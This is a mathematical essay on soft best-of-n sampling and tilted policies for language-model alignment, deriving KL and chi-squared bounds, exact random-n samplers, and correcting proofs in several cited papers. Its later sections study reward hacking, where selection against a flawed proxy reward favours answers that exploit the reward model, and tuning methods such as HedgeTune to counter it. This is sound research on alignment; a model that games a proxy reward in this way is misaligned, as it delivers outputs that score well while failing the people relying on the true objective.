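The main theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds KL(π_β‖π_soft) for every n. The proof uses the tilted weight w(y) = π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which has mean 1 under π_ref.

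1. Dividing A by Z turns the exact formula into π_soft(y|x) = π_β(y|x)·E[1/W], where W is the average of w(y) and the weights of n − 1 fresh draws.
2. The function 1/W is convex, so by Jensen's inequality E[1/W] is at least 1/E[W]. Since fresh draws have an average weight of 1, E[W] = 1 + (w(y) − 1)/n. The ratio π_β/π_soft is therefore at most 1 + (w(y) − 1)/n.
3. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over answers from π_β. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality now gives an upper bound of log(1 + (E_β[w] − 1)/n).
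4. E_β[w] − 1 is the sum of π_β²/π_ref over all answers, minus 1. This is the chi-squared divergence χ²(π_β‖π_ref).

The result is

**KL(π_β‖π_soft) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π_β‖π_ref)/n).**

The chi-squared divergence is also the variance of the tilted weight over draws from π_ref. Like KL, it is zero only when the two policies agree. But it averages the weight itself instead of its logarithm, so rare answers with large weights count for much more. A policy that produces only the best 1% of π_ref's answers has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. In general, 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL).

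In the three-answer example, χ² is 1.79. At n = 4 the bound is 0.37 and the true value is 0.122. At n = 16 the bound is 0.11 and the true value is 0.015.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, χ² cannot exceed sinh²(β/2), which gives a bound that requires no knowledge of the reward distribution:

KL(π_β‖π_soft) ≤ sinh²(β/2)/n.

To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 nats, this bound requires about 132 draws at β = 4 and about 55,000 at β = 10. For large β, increasing β by 1 multiplies the required number of draws by about e.

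These numbers describe the worst case, in which every answer has reward 0 or 1 and the answers with reward 1 are so rare that the tilted policy returns one of them half the time. At β = 10, one answer in 22,027 has reward 1. The distribution of the rewards can matter more than β. If the rewards are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, χ² is about 4 at β = 10, and the first bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 with 39 draws.

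### How fast the gap closes

The paper claims that its 1/n rate is the best possible, and supports this with an example and a lower bound. Both are wrong.

In the example, each answer has reward 0 or 1, and the paper states that the divergence equals χ²/n. With two equally likely answers and β = 1, the tilted policy returns the better answer with probability 0.731. Summing over the possible draws gives the exact values for soft best-of-n:

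| n | Probability of the better answer | Exact KL(π_β‖π_soft) | χ²/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.0296 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.678 | 0.0066 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 0.0015 | 0.027 |

The exact divergence falls by a factor of about four each time n doubles, so it shrinks like 1/n². This means χ²/n is not the leading term for large n either, although the paper's appendix presents it as such. The derivation leaves out a term for the random variation of A. The omitted term is as large as the ones kept, and without it the approximate probabilities do not sum to 1.

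With the missing term restored, the ratio π_soft/π_β for an answer is approximately 1 − (w(y) − E_β[w])/n. Soft best-of-n returns answers with unusually large weights too rarely and the rest too often. The relative errors are of order 1/n and average to zero under π_β. KL divergence depends on their squares, which gives

KL(π_β‖π_soft) ≈ Var_β(w)/(2n²)

for large n, where Var_β(w) is the variance of the weight under π_β. This requires the variance to be finite, which it always is for bounded rewards.

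The paper's claimed lower bound on total variation distance, the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of answers, is a constant divided by √(n−1). In the table, however, the distance falls from 0.231 to 0.025 as n goes from 1 to 8, roughly in proportion to 1/n. The proof implies that every answer is less likely under soft best-of-n than under π_β, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

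The upper bound remains valid, and no bound based on χ² and n alone could be much better. Suppose one answer has probability 1 in 100,000 under π_ref and 1% under π_β, and all the others share the same lower reward. Then χ² is about 10. At n = 1,000 the bound is 0.0099 and the true divergence is 0.0019, about a fifth as large. If the answer is ten times rarer under π_ref and n is ten times larger, both numbers stay almost the same. For a fixed prompt the true divergence eventually shrinks like 1/n², but with rare, heavily weighted answers this may not start until n is very large.

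### Expected reward and the direction of the divergence

For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also bounds the loss in expected reward. The loss is at most a fraction M/(M + n) of the tilted policy's expected reward, where M + 1 = exp(β)/Z. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, with β = 4 and n = 100, the bound is 3%. The 1/n rate is correct here because expected reward changes in proportion to the errors in the probabilities, not to their squares.

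KL(π_β‖π_soft) averages over answers from the tilted policy, so it is large when soft best-of-n misses answers that the tilted policy would return. The asymptotic theorems for ordinary best-of-n use the opposite direction, KL(π_bon‖π_β), so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

A recent theorem makes it possible to bound the opposite direction for soft best-of-n as well. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that KL(π_soft‖π_ref) is never larger than KL(π_β‖π_ref) for the same β. Soft best-of-n thus approaches the tilted policy without ever using more divergence. Since no policy with that much divergence or less can earn more than π_β, soft best-of-n also never has a higher expected reward. By the gap formula,

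KL(π_soft‖π_β) ≤ β·(E_β[r] − E_soft[r]).

Combined with the bound on the reward shortfall, this gives at most 0.09 nats in the example with β = 4 and n = 100.

None of these results shows that ordinary best-of-n is close to a tilted policy. Ordinary best-of-n corresponds to infinite β, where the target policy returns only the highest-reward answers. The earlier sections compared best-of-n with a tilted policy of the same KL divergence, which has a finite β.

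### Setting β and n together

In soft best-of-n, β sets the target and n determines how closely the procedure can approximate it. For rewards between 0 and 1, a corollary in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* guarantees a gap of at most ε if β ≤ log(1 + 4nε). With ε = 0.1, β can be up to about 3.7 for n = 100 and about 6.0 for n = 1,000.

A developer can usually do better by measuring the rewards. With a few thousand scored answers to a prompt, the developer can estimate χ² as the average of exp(2βr) divided by the square of the average of exp(βr), minus 1. The number of draws that guarantees a gap of at most ε is χ²/(exp(ε) − 1). If a handful of answers account for most of the first average, there are too few answers to trust the estimate.

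The table shows how the guarantee breaks down for n = 100 and standard normal rewards, for which χ² = exp(β²) − 1.

| β | KL(π_β‖π_ref) | exp(KL) | χ² | Bound on KL(π_β‖π_soft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 8.5 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 54 | 0.43 |
| 3.0 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 | 4.4 |

At β = 3, the tilted policy has a mean reward of 3, while the best of 100 draws averages 2.5, so no way of choosing among 100 draws could match the target. Phan and colleagues cite a rule from importance sampling theory that the number of draws needed grows roughly as exp(KL(π_β‖π_ref)). In the table, this exponential reaches 90 at β = 3, almost the entire budget.

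Matching the tilted policy takes more draws than best-of-n uses to reach the same divergence from π_ref. For normal rewards, soft best-of-n needs 25 draws to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 from the tilted policy that has the same divergence as best-of-4, and about 13,000 draws for the one that has the same divergence as best-of-100. The bound is loose, so the true numbers are lower. Ordinary best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring of its n draws, so it is the better choice for someone who trusts the reward and only wants the highest score.

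The selection probabilities show when β is too large for n. A common measure is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared selection probabilities. It equals n when all draws are equally likely to be selected and approaches 1 as one draw's probability approaches 1. If one of 16 draws has a 90% chance of being selected and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 1.2, and the procedure is nearly ordinary best-of-n.

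Phan and colleagues study another measure, log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. It lies between 0 and log n, and in the same example it is 2.18 out of a possible 2.77. Its average over many sets of n draws has useful properties:

- It is never less than KL(π_soft‖π_ref), so it gives an upper limit on how far the sampler has moved from the reference policy.
- It never exceeds KL(π_β‖π_ref) by more than log 2, or about 0.69 nats.
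- It converges to KL(π_β‖π_ref) as n grows.

If the average keeps rising noticeably each time n doubles, n is still too small for the chosen β. In simulations, averaging over 16 sets of draws was enough for a reliable upper limit, and averaging over 64 sets gave a result very close to the true average.

Neither measure accounts for answers that never appear in the sample. In the earlier example with one high-reward answer in a million, 1,000 draws would almost certainly all have a reward of 0. The effective sample size would then be 1,000 and the entropy measure would be 0, suggesting a perfect approximation, even though the tilted policy nearly always returns the missing answer.

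### How far it can move from the reference policy

For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that

KL(π_soft‖π_ref) ≤ log(n/(1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR))).

An answer is most likely to be selected when it has reward R and all the other draws have reward 0. Its chance of being selected is then 1/(1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR)). Multiplying by n gives the largest factor by which soft best-of-n can raise any answer's probability. The bound follows because the average logarithm of the factor cannot exceed the logarithm of its maximum. With n = 16, β = 2 and R = 1, no answer becomes more than 5.3 times as likely as under π_ref, whereas ordinary best-of-16 allows a factor of up to 16.

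As β grows, the bound approaches log n, which is looser than the usual best-of-n formula, log n − (n−1)/n. We can use the Gumbel form to show that this formula is also an upper bound for soft best-of-n at every β. If we treat each answer and its noise as one item, soft best-of-n is best-of-n over these items, and ties have probability zero. The divergence for the items is therefore exactly log n − (n−1)/n, and discarding the noise afterwards cannot increase it.

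As n grows, the bound from Aminian and colleagues approaches βR regardless of how common high rewards are. The limit from Phan and colleagues, KL(π_β‖π_ref), can be much lower. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, β = 4 and n = 16, this limit is 0.48 nats, compared with 2.53 for the bound from Aminian and colleagues and 1.84 from the Gumbel argument.

### Getting closer with the same number of draws

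Soft best-of-n chooses heavily weighted answers slightly too rarely, but changing the selection probabilities can correct most of the error. *Improved Sampling‐Importance Resampling and Reduced Bias Importance Sampling* (Skare, Bølviken and Holden, 2003) showed that a simple adjustment of this kind converges faster. For example, one can divide each draw's exp(β r) by the sum of exp(β r) over the *other* draws, and choose in proportion to the result. This cancels the error of order 1/n. In the example with two equally likely answers and four draws, the adjusted method returns the better answer with probability 0.733, compared with 0.678 for ordinary soft best-of-n and a target of 0.731. It still cannot return an answer that was not drawn.

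Another approach is to repeat the selection. In iterated sampling-importance resampling, the sampler keeps the chosen answer, draws n − 1 new ones, chooses again among all n, and repeats. *NEO* notes that n can be as small as 2. The tilted policy π_β is the stationary distribution of this process, so the output's distribution converges to π_β with more rounds, even with n fixed.

The speed of convergence depends on L, the largest tilted weight. Each round multiplies the total variation distance from π_β by at most 1 − (n−1)/(2L + n − 2). With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, β = 4 and n = 10, this factor is about 0.44, so five rounds reduce the distance to less than 2% of its initial value. The rounds must run in order, but the model can generate all the draws in parallel beforehand. *Iterated sampling importance resampling with adaptive number of proposals* (2025) examines how to vary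 the number of draws between rounds.

### Drawing from a smaller model

Most of the cost of soft best-of-n lies in generating n answers with a large model. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, draw the answers from a smaller model, π_S, and correct for the difference. The tilted policy for the large model can be written as

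π_β(y|x) = π_S(y|x)·exp(β r̃(x, y))/Z(x), with r̃ = r + (1/β)·log(π_ref/π_S).

Soft best-of-n with draws from π_S and the adjusted reward r̃ therefore has the same target. The adjustment lowers the reward of answers that the small model produces more often than the large model would, and raises the reward of those it produces less often. The large model must still calculate the probability of each draw, but it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, which is much faster than writing them one by one.

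The full method works on one step of a solution at a time:

1. The small model writes n candidates for the next step.
2. A reward model that can judge partial solutions scores them, and the sampler chooses one by soft best-of-n with r̃.
3. If the chosen candidate's r̃ is at least a threshold, the sampler keeps it.
4. Otherwise, the large model writes n new candidates, and the sampler chooses one by ordinary soft best-of-n with r.

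The researchers tested pairs of Qwen models on five sets of mathematics and science problems, with small draft models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and large models of 7 and 14 billion. Guided Speculative Inference was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model alone. It approached the accuracy of soft best-of-n with the large model and exceeded it in some settings. It kept 77% to 92% of the small model's steps and reduced the total time per problem by up to 28%.

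The accuracy results do not show that the output is close to the tilted policy. For the version without steps 3 and 4, Geuter and colleagues prove that KL(π_β‖π_soft) is at most ε if

n ≥ ((χ²(π_ref‖π_S) + 1)·exp(2βR) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1),

where R is the maximum reward. Their experiments used β = 20, rewards between 0 and 1, and n up to 256. Even if the two models were identical, the theorem would require about 2 × 10^18 draws for a gap of 0.1. The actual gap may be far smaller than the theorem allows, but they did not measure it.

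Steps 3 and 4 improve accuracy, especially at small n, but they change the distribution the method converges to as n grows. Suppose the tilted policy returns a step below the threshold half the time. With unlimited draws, the sampler rejects half of its first choices, and half of the replacements also fall below the threshold, so it returns such steps only a quarter of the time. The full method therefore does not converge to π_β. The shift toward higher adjusted rewards may explain why it sometimes beats soft best-of-n with the large model.

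## Drawing the number of samples at random

Best-of-n draws a whole number of answers, so it reaches only isolated points on the curve of reward against KL divergence. Without ties in reward, the divergence from π_ref is 0 nats for best-of-1, 0.19 for best-of-2 and 0.43 for best-of-3, so no choice of n gives 0.1 nats.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) ran into this limit. It forecasts how much human ratings improve when a policy moves slightly towards higher proxy scores, and relies on the forecasts only within a checked range of up to 0.10 nats. Across 191 pairings of a proxy score with a human rating and eleven values of n from 2 to 64, only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n policies fell within that range. All four used n = 2, in data where 85–89% of the items shared the top proxy score.

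Beirami and colleagues note that the best-of-n formula extends to fractional n, but that it is not obvious how to sample from the resulting distribution. A simpler way to get policies between those for whole-number n is to run best-of-n with probability α and otherwise return a single ordinary draw. With n = 2 and α = 0.75, the resulting policy has a divergence of 0.100 nats and a win rate against π_ref of 62.5%. The lowest possible divergence for that win rate is 0.096 nats. Choosing the distribution of n more carefully can remove the excess.

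### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose drawing n from a shifted Poisson distribution. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, has one setting, μ > 0:

1. Draw a whole number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
2. Set n = k + 1, so that there is always at least one answer.
3. Run best-of-n.

The average number of answers is μ + 1. Since μ can take any positive value, the divergence from π_ref varies continuously from zero upwards.

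Suppose that the rewards of π_ref's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the reward equals the quantile u. The returned answer has a quantile of at most u only if the guaranteed draw and all k extra draws do. This has probability u·E[u^k], which is u·exp(−μ(1 − u)) for a Poisson variable. Differentiating gives the density

(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

The exponential factor is a tilt by u with strength μ. The factor μu + 1 strengthens the tilt, so the closest tilted policy has a β somewhat above μ. For example, at μ = 3.4, the tilted policy with the same expected reward has β = 4.51.

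Khalaf and colleagues give the divergence from π_ref as

log(μ + 1) − 1 + exp(−μ − 1)·[Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1)]/μ,

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard special function. Their proof contains a misprinted antiderivative, but the formula is correct. At μ = 1 it gives 0.107 nats, which agrees with integrating the density directly.

They then compare Best-of-Poisson with the tilted policy that has the same expected reward, and report that its divergence from π_ref is higher by at most 0.007 nats. That bound is loose, since recomputing the difference from their formulas gives a maximum of about 0.0007 nats, near μ = 3.4. Because the two policies have the same expected reward, the gap formula implies that this difference equals KL(π‖π_β), where π is the Best-of-Poisson policy. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities they assign to any set of answers therefore differ by less than 2 percentage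 points. For best-of-4, the corresponding divergence is 0.019 nats, nearly thirty times as large.

### An exact version

A small change to the distribution of n removes the remaining error. If c is the strength of the tilt by the quantile u, as distinct from the β applied to r, the target density is c·exp(cu)/(exp(c) − 1).

1. Expand the exponential as a power series: exp(cu) = 1 + cu + c²u²/2! + c³u³/3! + …
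2. The term containing u^(n−1) is c^(n−1)·u^(n−1)/(n−1)!, which equals (1/c)·(cⁿ/n!)·n·u^(n−1). The last part, n·u^(n−1), is the density of best-of-n.
3. Multiplying the series by c/(exp(c) − 1) gives the target as a weighted sum of best-of-n densities, in which best-of-n has weight cⁿ/(n!·(exp(c) − 1)).
4. These weights are the probabilities that a Poisson variable with mean c equals n, given that it is at least 1.

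The exact sampler therefore draws n from a Poisson distribution with mean c, draws again if the result is zero, and runs best-of-n. It must draw a new n for each request, because any fixed n gives an ordinary best-of-n policy, and only the average of these policies over n is the tilted policy.

The same identity appears in statistical work on reliability. Fatima and Reinert (2022), in *Stein's Method for Poisson-Exponential Distributions*, study systems whose lifetime is the longest of a random number of hidden lifetimes. The maximum of N independent draws has density p·G′(F), where p and F are the density and cumulative distribution of one draw and G(x) is the average of x^N. If N is a Poisson variable with rate c, conditioned on being at least 1, then G(x) = (exp(cx) − 1)/(exp(c) − 1). For uniform draws, p = 1 and F = u, so the density is G′(u), which is the target density above.

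Matrenok and colleagues train a model to approximate this target policy, using estimated quantiles as rewards. The random-n sampler needs no training or quantile estimates. It only has to pick the highest-scoring of n answers, so, like best-of-n, it is unaffected by any order-preserving change in the reward.

### What the randomness costs

The average number of draws is c/(1 − exp(−c)), or about 5.03 for c = 5. No exact sampler that returns one of its own draws from π_ref can use fewer on average. The target policy multiplies the probability of the very best answers by c/(1 − exp(−c)), and such a sampler can multiply the probability of a set of answers by at most its average number of draws, just as best-of-n can multiply it by at most n.

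Rejection sampling, a standard exact method, takes the same number of draws on average as the random-n sampler. *Q-Probe* (2024), a paper on choosing among a model's samples with a small learned scorer, describes it for a tilted policy: draw an answer, accept it with probability exp(β r)/M, where M is at least every exp(β r), and otherwise try again. With u as the reward, the smallest valid M is exp(c), and the average number of draws is c/(1 − exp(−c)). But rejection sampling requires each answer's quantile, and its number of draws varies more. At c = 5, it needs more than ten draws 11% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the random-n sampler. The random-n sampler also sets n at the start, so the model can generate all the answers in parallel.

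A developer can cap n with little effect. At c = 5, n exceeds 16 about twice in 100,000 requests, so a cap of 16 changes the probability of any set of answers by at most about 0.00002.

However, randomizing n uses computation less efficiently than fixing it. The table compares three ways to reach a win rate of 80%.

| Method | Average draws | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.636 |
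| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.67 | 4.67 | 0.618 |
| Exact mixture, c = 4.80 | 4.84 | 0.617 |

The exact mixture uses 21% more draws than best-of-4 to save 3% of the divergence. The win rate of best-of-n is n/(n+1), which rises more slowly as n grows, so requests with few draws lose more win rate than requests with many draws gain. At a win rate of 95%, the mixture needs 20 draws on average instead of 19, and the divergence falls only from 1.997 to 1.996 nats. Random n is most useful for small divergences, where consecutive values of n give divergences that are far apart, or when someone needs an exact tilted policy.

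### The target is a tilt by rank

Khalaf and colleagues say that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because a developer can convert any reward to its quantile. The conversion leaves both sampling methods unchanged, but it replaces the optimum for r with the optimum for u. These optima are the same only if r is already uniform on the prompt. If r is uniform between a and b, the matching strength for u is c = β(b − a).

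With normally distributed rewards, the exact mixture for u only approximates the tilted policy for r. At a divergence of 0.636 nats, its expected reward is 1.07 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4 and 1.13 for the tilted policy. Its divergence from the tilted policy is 0.06 nats, compared with 0.11 for best-of-4. Randomizing n helps because it spreads the returned rewards more widely.

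### Which tilted policies are mixtures

Could some other distribution of n produce the tilted policy for r exactly? If p_n is the probability of drawing n, the mixture weights an answer at quantile u by

w(u) = p₁ + 2p₂u + 3p₃u² + 4p₄u³ + …

A tilted policy is therefore a mixture of best-of-n policies exactly when its weight w(u) is a power series in u with no negative coefficients. The probability of drawing n samples is the coefficient of u^(n−1) divided by n. These probabilities sum to 1 because w(u) averages 1 over the quantiles. The average number of samples is w(1), the weight of the very best answers.

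Equivalently, w and all its derivatives must be nonnegative for u between 0 and 1. So the weight must rise at a constant or increasing rate as u increases, and that requirement alone rules out many rewards.

| Reward as a function of u | Distribution of n | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
| u (uniform) | Poisson with mean β, given n ≥ 1 | β/(1 − exp(−β)) |
| −log(1 − u) (exponential upper tail) | After draw number k, stop with probability (1 − β)/k | Infinite |
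| log u (the log-quantile reward) | Always β + 1, for whole β only | β + 1 |
| Normal | None | – |

When rewards are normally distributed, no random choice of n reproduces the tilted policy exactly. Normal rewards have no lower limit, and the tilted weight rises from zero with infinite slope at u = 0, which no power series can match. For the log-quantile reward, the weight is proportional to u^β, which is a power series only when β is a whole number, so no random choice of n reproduces "best-of-2.5" exactly.

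A reward works at every β for which the tilted policy exists if and only if it has a lowest value and its excess over that value is a power series in u with no negative coefficients. The condition is sufficient because the exponential of such a series also has no negative coefficients. It is necessary because exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r when β is small, so a negative coefficient in the reward would also appear in the weight. Unless a qualifying reward is uniformly distributed, its density is highest near its lowest value and decreases steadily above it.

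With the exponential upper tail, best-of-4 had a gap of 0.31 nats, the largest among the four reward distributions compared earlier. Drawing n at random removes this gap, but the average number of draws is infinite. With β = 1/2, half of all requests need only one draw, while about 1 in 56 needs more than 1,000. Any exact sampler that returns its own draws also has an infinite average, because the tilted policy multiplies the probability of the best answers by a factor with no upper limit. The rule in the table also requires the developer to know that the rewards have this distribution and what their scale is, so it loses the main advantage of using ranks.

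### Ties

With ties, the best-of-n weight for a group of answers with the same reward is (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ)/(F − F⁻), where F and F⁻ are the probabilities that a draw scores no higher than the group and strictly lower. Averaging over the exact sampler's distribution of n gives

(exp(cF) − exp(cF⁻))/((exp(c) − 1)·(F − F⁻)).

This is the average of the target density over the quantiles from F⁻ to F. If each group of tied answers has low total probability, the density hardly varies within the group, and the result is almost the same as tilting by u. If the groups have high total probability, the result depends on how the developer defines the quantile of a tied answer.

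Suppose a grader marks answers right or wrong, and the model is right 20% of the time. With c = 5, the random-n sampler returns a right answer 64% of the time. Tilting by the quantile with the same strength gives 40% if the quantile counts all ties and 75% if it counts half of them. The sampler's output is still a tilted policy for the original right-or-wrong reward, with β = log 7, or about 1.95, because there are only two reward values. But the sampler no longer produces that policy with the fewest draws possible, since it uses 5.03 draws on average to make each right answer only 3.2 times as likely as under π_ref.

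## When the reward model is wrong

In practice, the reward r used for selection is a proxy, usually a learned estimate of the true reward. The tilted policy π_β is optimal for the proxy but may not be optimal for the true reward. If the true reward lies between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality implies that two policies differ in expected true reward by at most R·√(KL/2). So a best-of-n policy that is close to π_β in KL divergence has about the same expected true reward as π_β, even if that reward is low.

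When best-of-n and the tilted policy differ substantially, either can be better. Suppose proxy rewards are normally distributed, and compare best-of-64 with the tilted policy at the same KL. If the average true reward increases linearly with the proxy reward, the tilted policy is still better because its expected proxy reward is higher. But suppose the top 0.1% of answers by proxy reward exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worthless. The tilted policy returns one of these answers 28% of the time, compared with 6% for best-of-64.

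### How true reward changes with n

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as selection gets stronger under best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, the expected true reward changes direction at most once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall (reward hacking), and a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking. The only condition on the true reward is that it is bounded.

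That condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers with proxy quantiles between 0.6 and 0.8 or above 0.999, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then 0.20 at n = 1, 0.30 at n = 3, 0.03 at n = 25 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

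The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if t(u), the average true reward at proxy quantile u, has a single peak:

1. For any level c, t(u) − c changes sign at most twice.
2. Averaging over the best-of-n densities n·u^(n−1) cannot add sign changes, so the expected true reward crosses the level c at most twice as n grows.
3. A curve with two peaks would cross some level at least three times, so there is at most one peak.

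The same argument works for the tilted policy as β grows.

Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has one peak. It is proportional to u^12·(1 − u) and scaled to a maximum of 1. Ordinary answers average 0.19. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68, at n = 12 and n = 13, and falls to 0.32 by n = 80. The tilted policy with u as its reward peaks at 0.67, near β = 13.5. Here, choosing the right n or β matters far more than choosing between the two policies.

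### Finding the best setting

HedgeTune, the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the turning point directly:

1. Collect answers from π_ref and give each one a proxy score and a true score. The true score can come from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u.
3. Estimate how fast the expected true reward changes with the setting, and search for the value at which this slope is zero.
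4. For best-of-n, round the result to a whole number.

For best-of-n, the slope is zero when

∫ t(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

Equivalently, the true reward and log u have zero covariance among the answers that best-of-n returns. For the tilted policy, the corresponding condition is zero covariance between the true reward and r under π_β. In both cases, optimization should therefore stop when a higher value of the optimized reward is no longer associated with a higher true reward.

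A zero slope can also mark a low point or the smaller of two peaks. Even if the curve for every prompt has one peak, the average over prompts can have several. Once the true scores exist, calculating the true reward for every n from the same pool of answers and choosing the n with the highest value is safer than looking for a zero slope. If no true scores are available, Khalaf and colleagues suggest an ordinary search over settings using preference data.

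The first experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, written by a Pythia-1.4B model. The proxy reward equaled the true reward except among the best summaries, whose order it reversed. The share of summaries reversed ranged from 5% to 20%. Even at 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25% of the labels corrupted in some training sets. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the preference labels and the true scores. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies, the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. With others, it fell or stayed flat and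 then rose at large n, so a developer who stopped increasing n at the first decline would have missed the later gain.

Soft best-of-n with a tuned β reached the same peak as best-of-n and stayed nearly level as n grew. This is expected because, for a fixed β, its output approaches π_β instead of concentrating on the highest proxy scores. Being close to a tilted policy is useful here if the developer chose β using true scores. But the turning-point theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues found its tuning numerically unstable.

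### Regret under a proxy reward

Aminian and colleagues bound the regret, which is the highest possible true reward minus the policy's expected true reward. For soft best-of-n with rewards between 0 and R, the regret is at most

√ε_β·(√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R·√(½·log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + (log C_true)/β.

C_proxy is 1 divided by the probability that π_ref writes an answer with the highest proxy reward, and C_true is the same for the true reward. The error term is

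ε_β = (1/β)·log E[exp(β·(true reward − proxy reward)²)], averaged over π_ref.

It rises from the mean squared error at β = 0 to the largest squared error as β goes to infinity. The first term in the bound is therefore due to errors in the proxy, the second to having only n draws, and the third to using a finite β.

For ordinary best-of-n, the third term disappears and ε_∞ replaces ε_β. A finite β therefore gives the smaller bound when

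(√ε_∞ − √ε_β)·(√C_proxy + √C_true) > (log C_true)/β.

The printed version of this condition leaves out the square roots on the errors. With a perfect proxy, the left side is zero and best-of-n has the smaller regret bound. Soft best-of-n, with a finite β, looks better when a few answers have very large errors. But the condition only compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that soft best-of-n has less regret.

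The same proof gives a better bound if we replace C_proxy with 1 + χ²(π_β‖π_ref), C_true in the first term with the corresponding quantity for the true reward, and ε_β with the ordinary mean squared error, which does not depend on β. A finite β then helps because the tilted policy does not put all its probability on a few rare answers.

Suppose there are a million equally likely answers, both rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the root mean squared error is 0.01. As n grows, the improved bound for best-of-n approaches 20, which is useless for a reward that never exceeds 1. At β = 100, the bound for soft best-of-n approaches 0.28. If the answer with the highest proxy score is worthless, best-of-n returns it almost every time once n is far above a million. The tilted policy returns it about once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-100 returns it no more often, so a moderate n also protects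 against this error.

Aminian and colleagues drew answers from the Olmo-2 1B model to prompts that test for harmful responses. GPT-4o's harmlessness ratings, from 0 to 2, served as the true reward. They compared a strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B, with a weaker one, Beaver 7B. With the weaker model, the true reward fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the fall.

### Best-of-n and tilting with the same proxies

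The experiment by Aouad and colleagues, described in the first section, gives the most direct comparison. They used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preference labels.

For both methods, the highest true reward reached at any strength grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The table shows how much of the variance this formula explains.

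| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Noiseless | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | 97.2% | 97.0% |

About a third of the labels in the noisy sets differed from the noiseless labels. Each method had its own fitted constants, so the fits do not show that the peaks were equally high.

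Their theory explains why the two methods face a similar limit. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, no policy with a divergence budget of K can gain more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit, however the policy selects its answers. They also construct a method that can use a budget of about half that logarithm. Ten times as much preference data therefore supports a value of n somewhere between 3 and 10 times as large. This is only a rough guide, because the true rewards for the four prompts they examined were not normally distributed.

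### Choosing a different target

Other researchers change how the answer is selected, and most of their methods no longer target the tilted policy for the proxy. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies an answer's probability under π_ref, before normalization.

| Method | Weight | Is π_β the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with tuned n | u^(n−1) | Only if r is log u, up to scale and a constant |
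| Soft best-of-n with tuned β | exp(β r), for large n | Yes |
| Chi-squared regularization | r − ν, or 0 if that is negative | No |
| Top-quantile selection | 1 in the top 1/M, otherwise 0 | No |
| Best-of-Tails | (1 + (α−1)·β r)^(1/(α−1)) | Only as α approaches 1 |
| SLOP | exp(β r)·π_ref^(1/T − 1) | Yes, but with a tempered reference model |

In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n degrades at large n when the proxy has a fixed mean squared error. They proposed replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The reason for this choice is that a policy's expected proxy reward and expected true reward can differ by at most

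(root mean squared error)·√(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)).

A small KL divergence does not give comparable protection. A policy that returns an answer 5% of the time, when π_ref returns it one time in a million, has a KL divergence of only 0.49 nats from π_ref but a chi-squared divergence of about 2,500.

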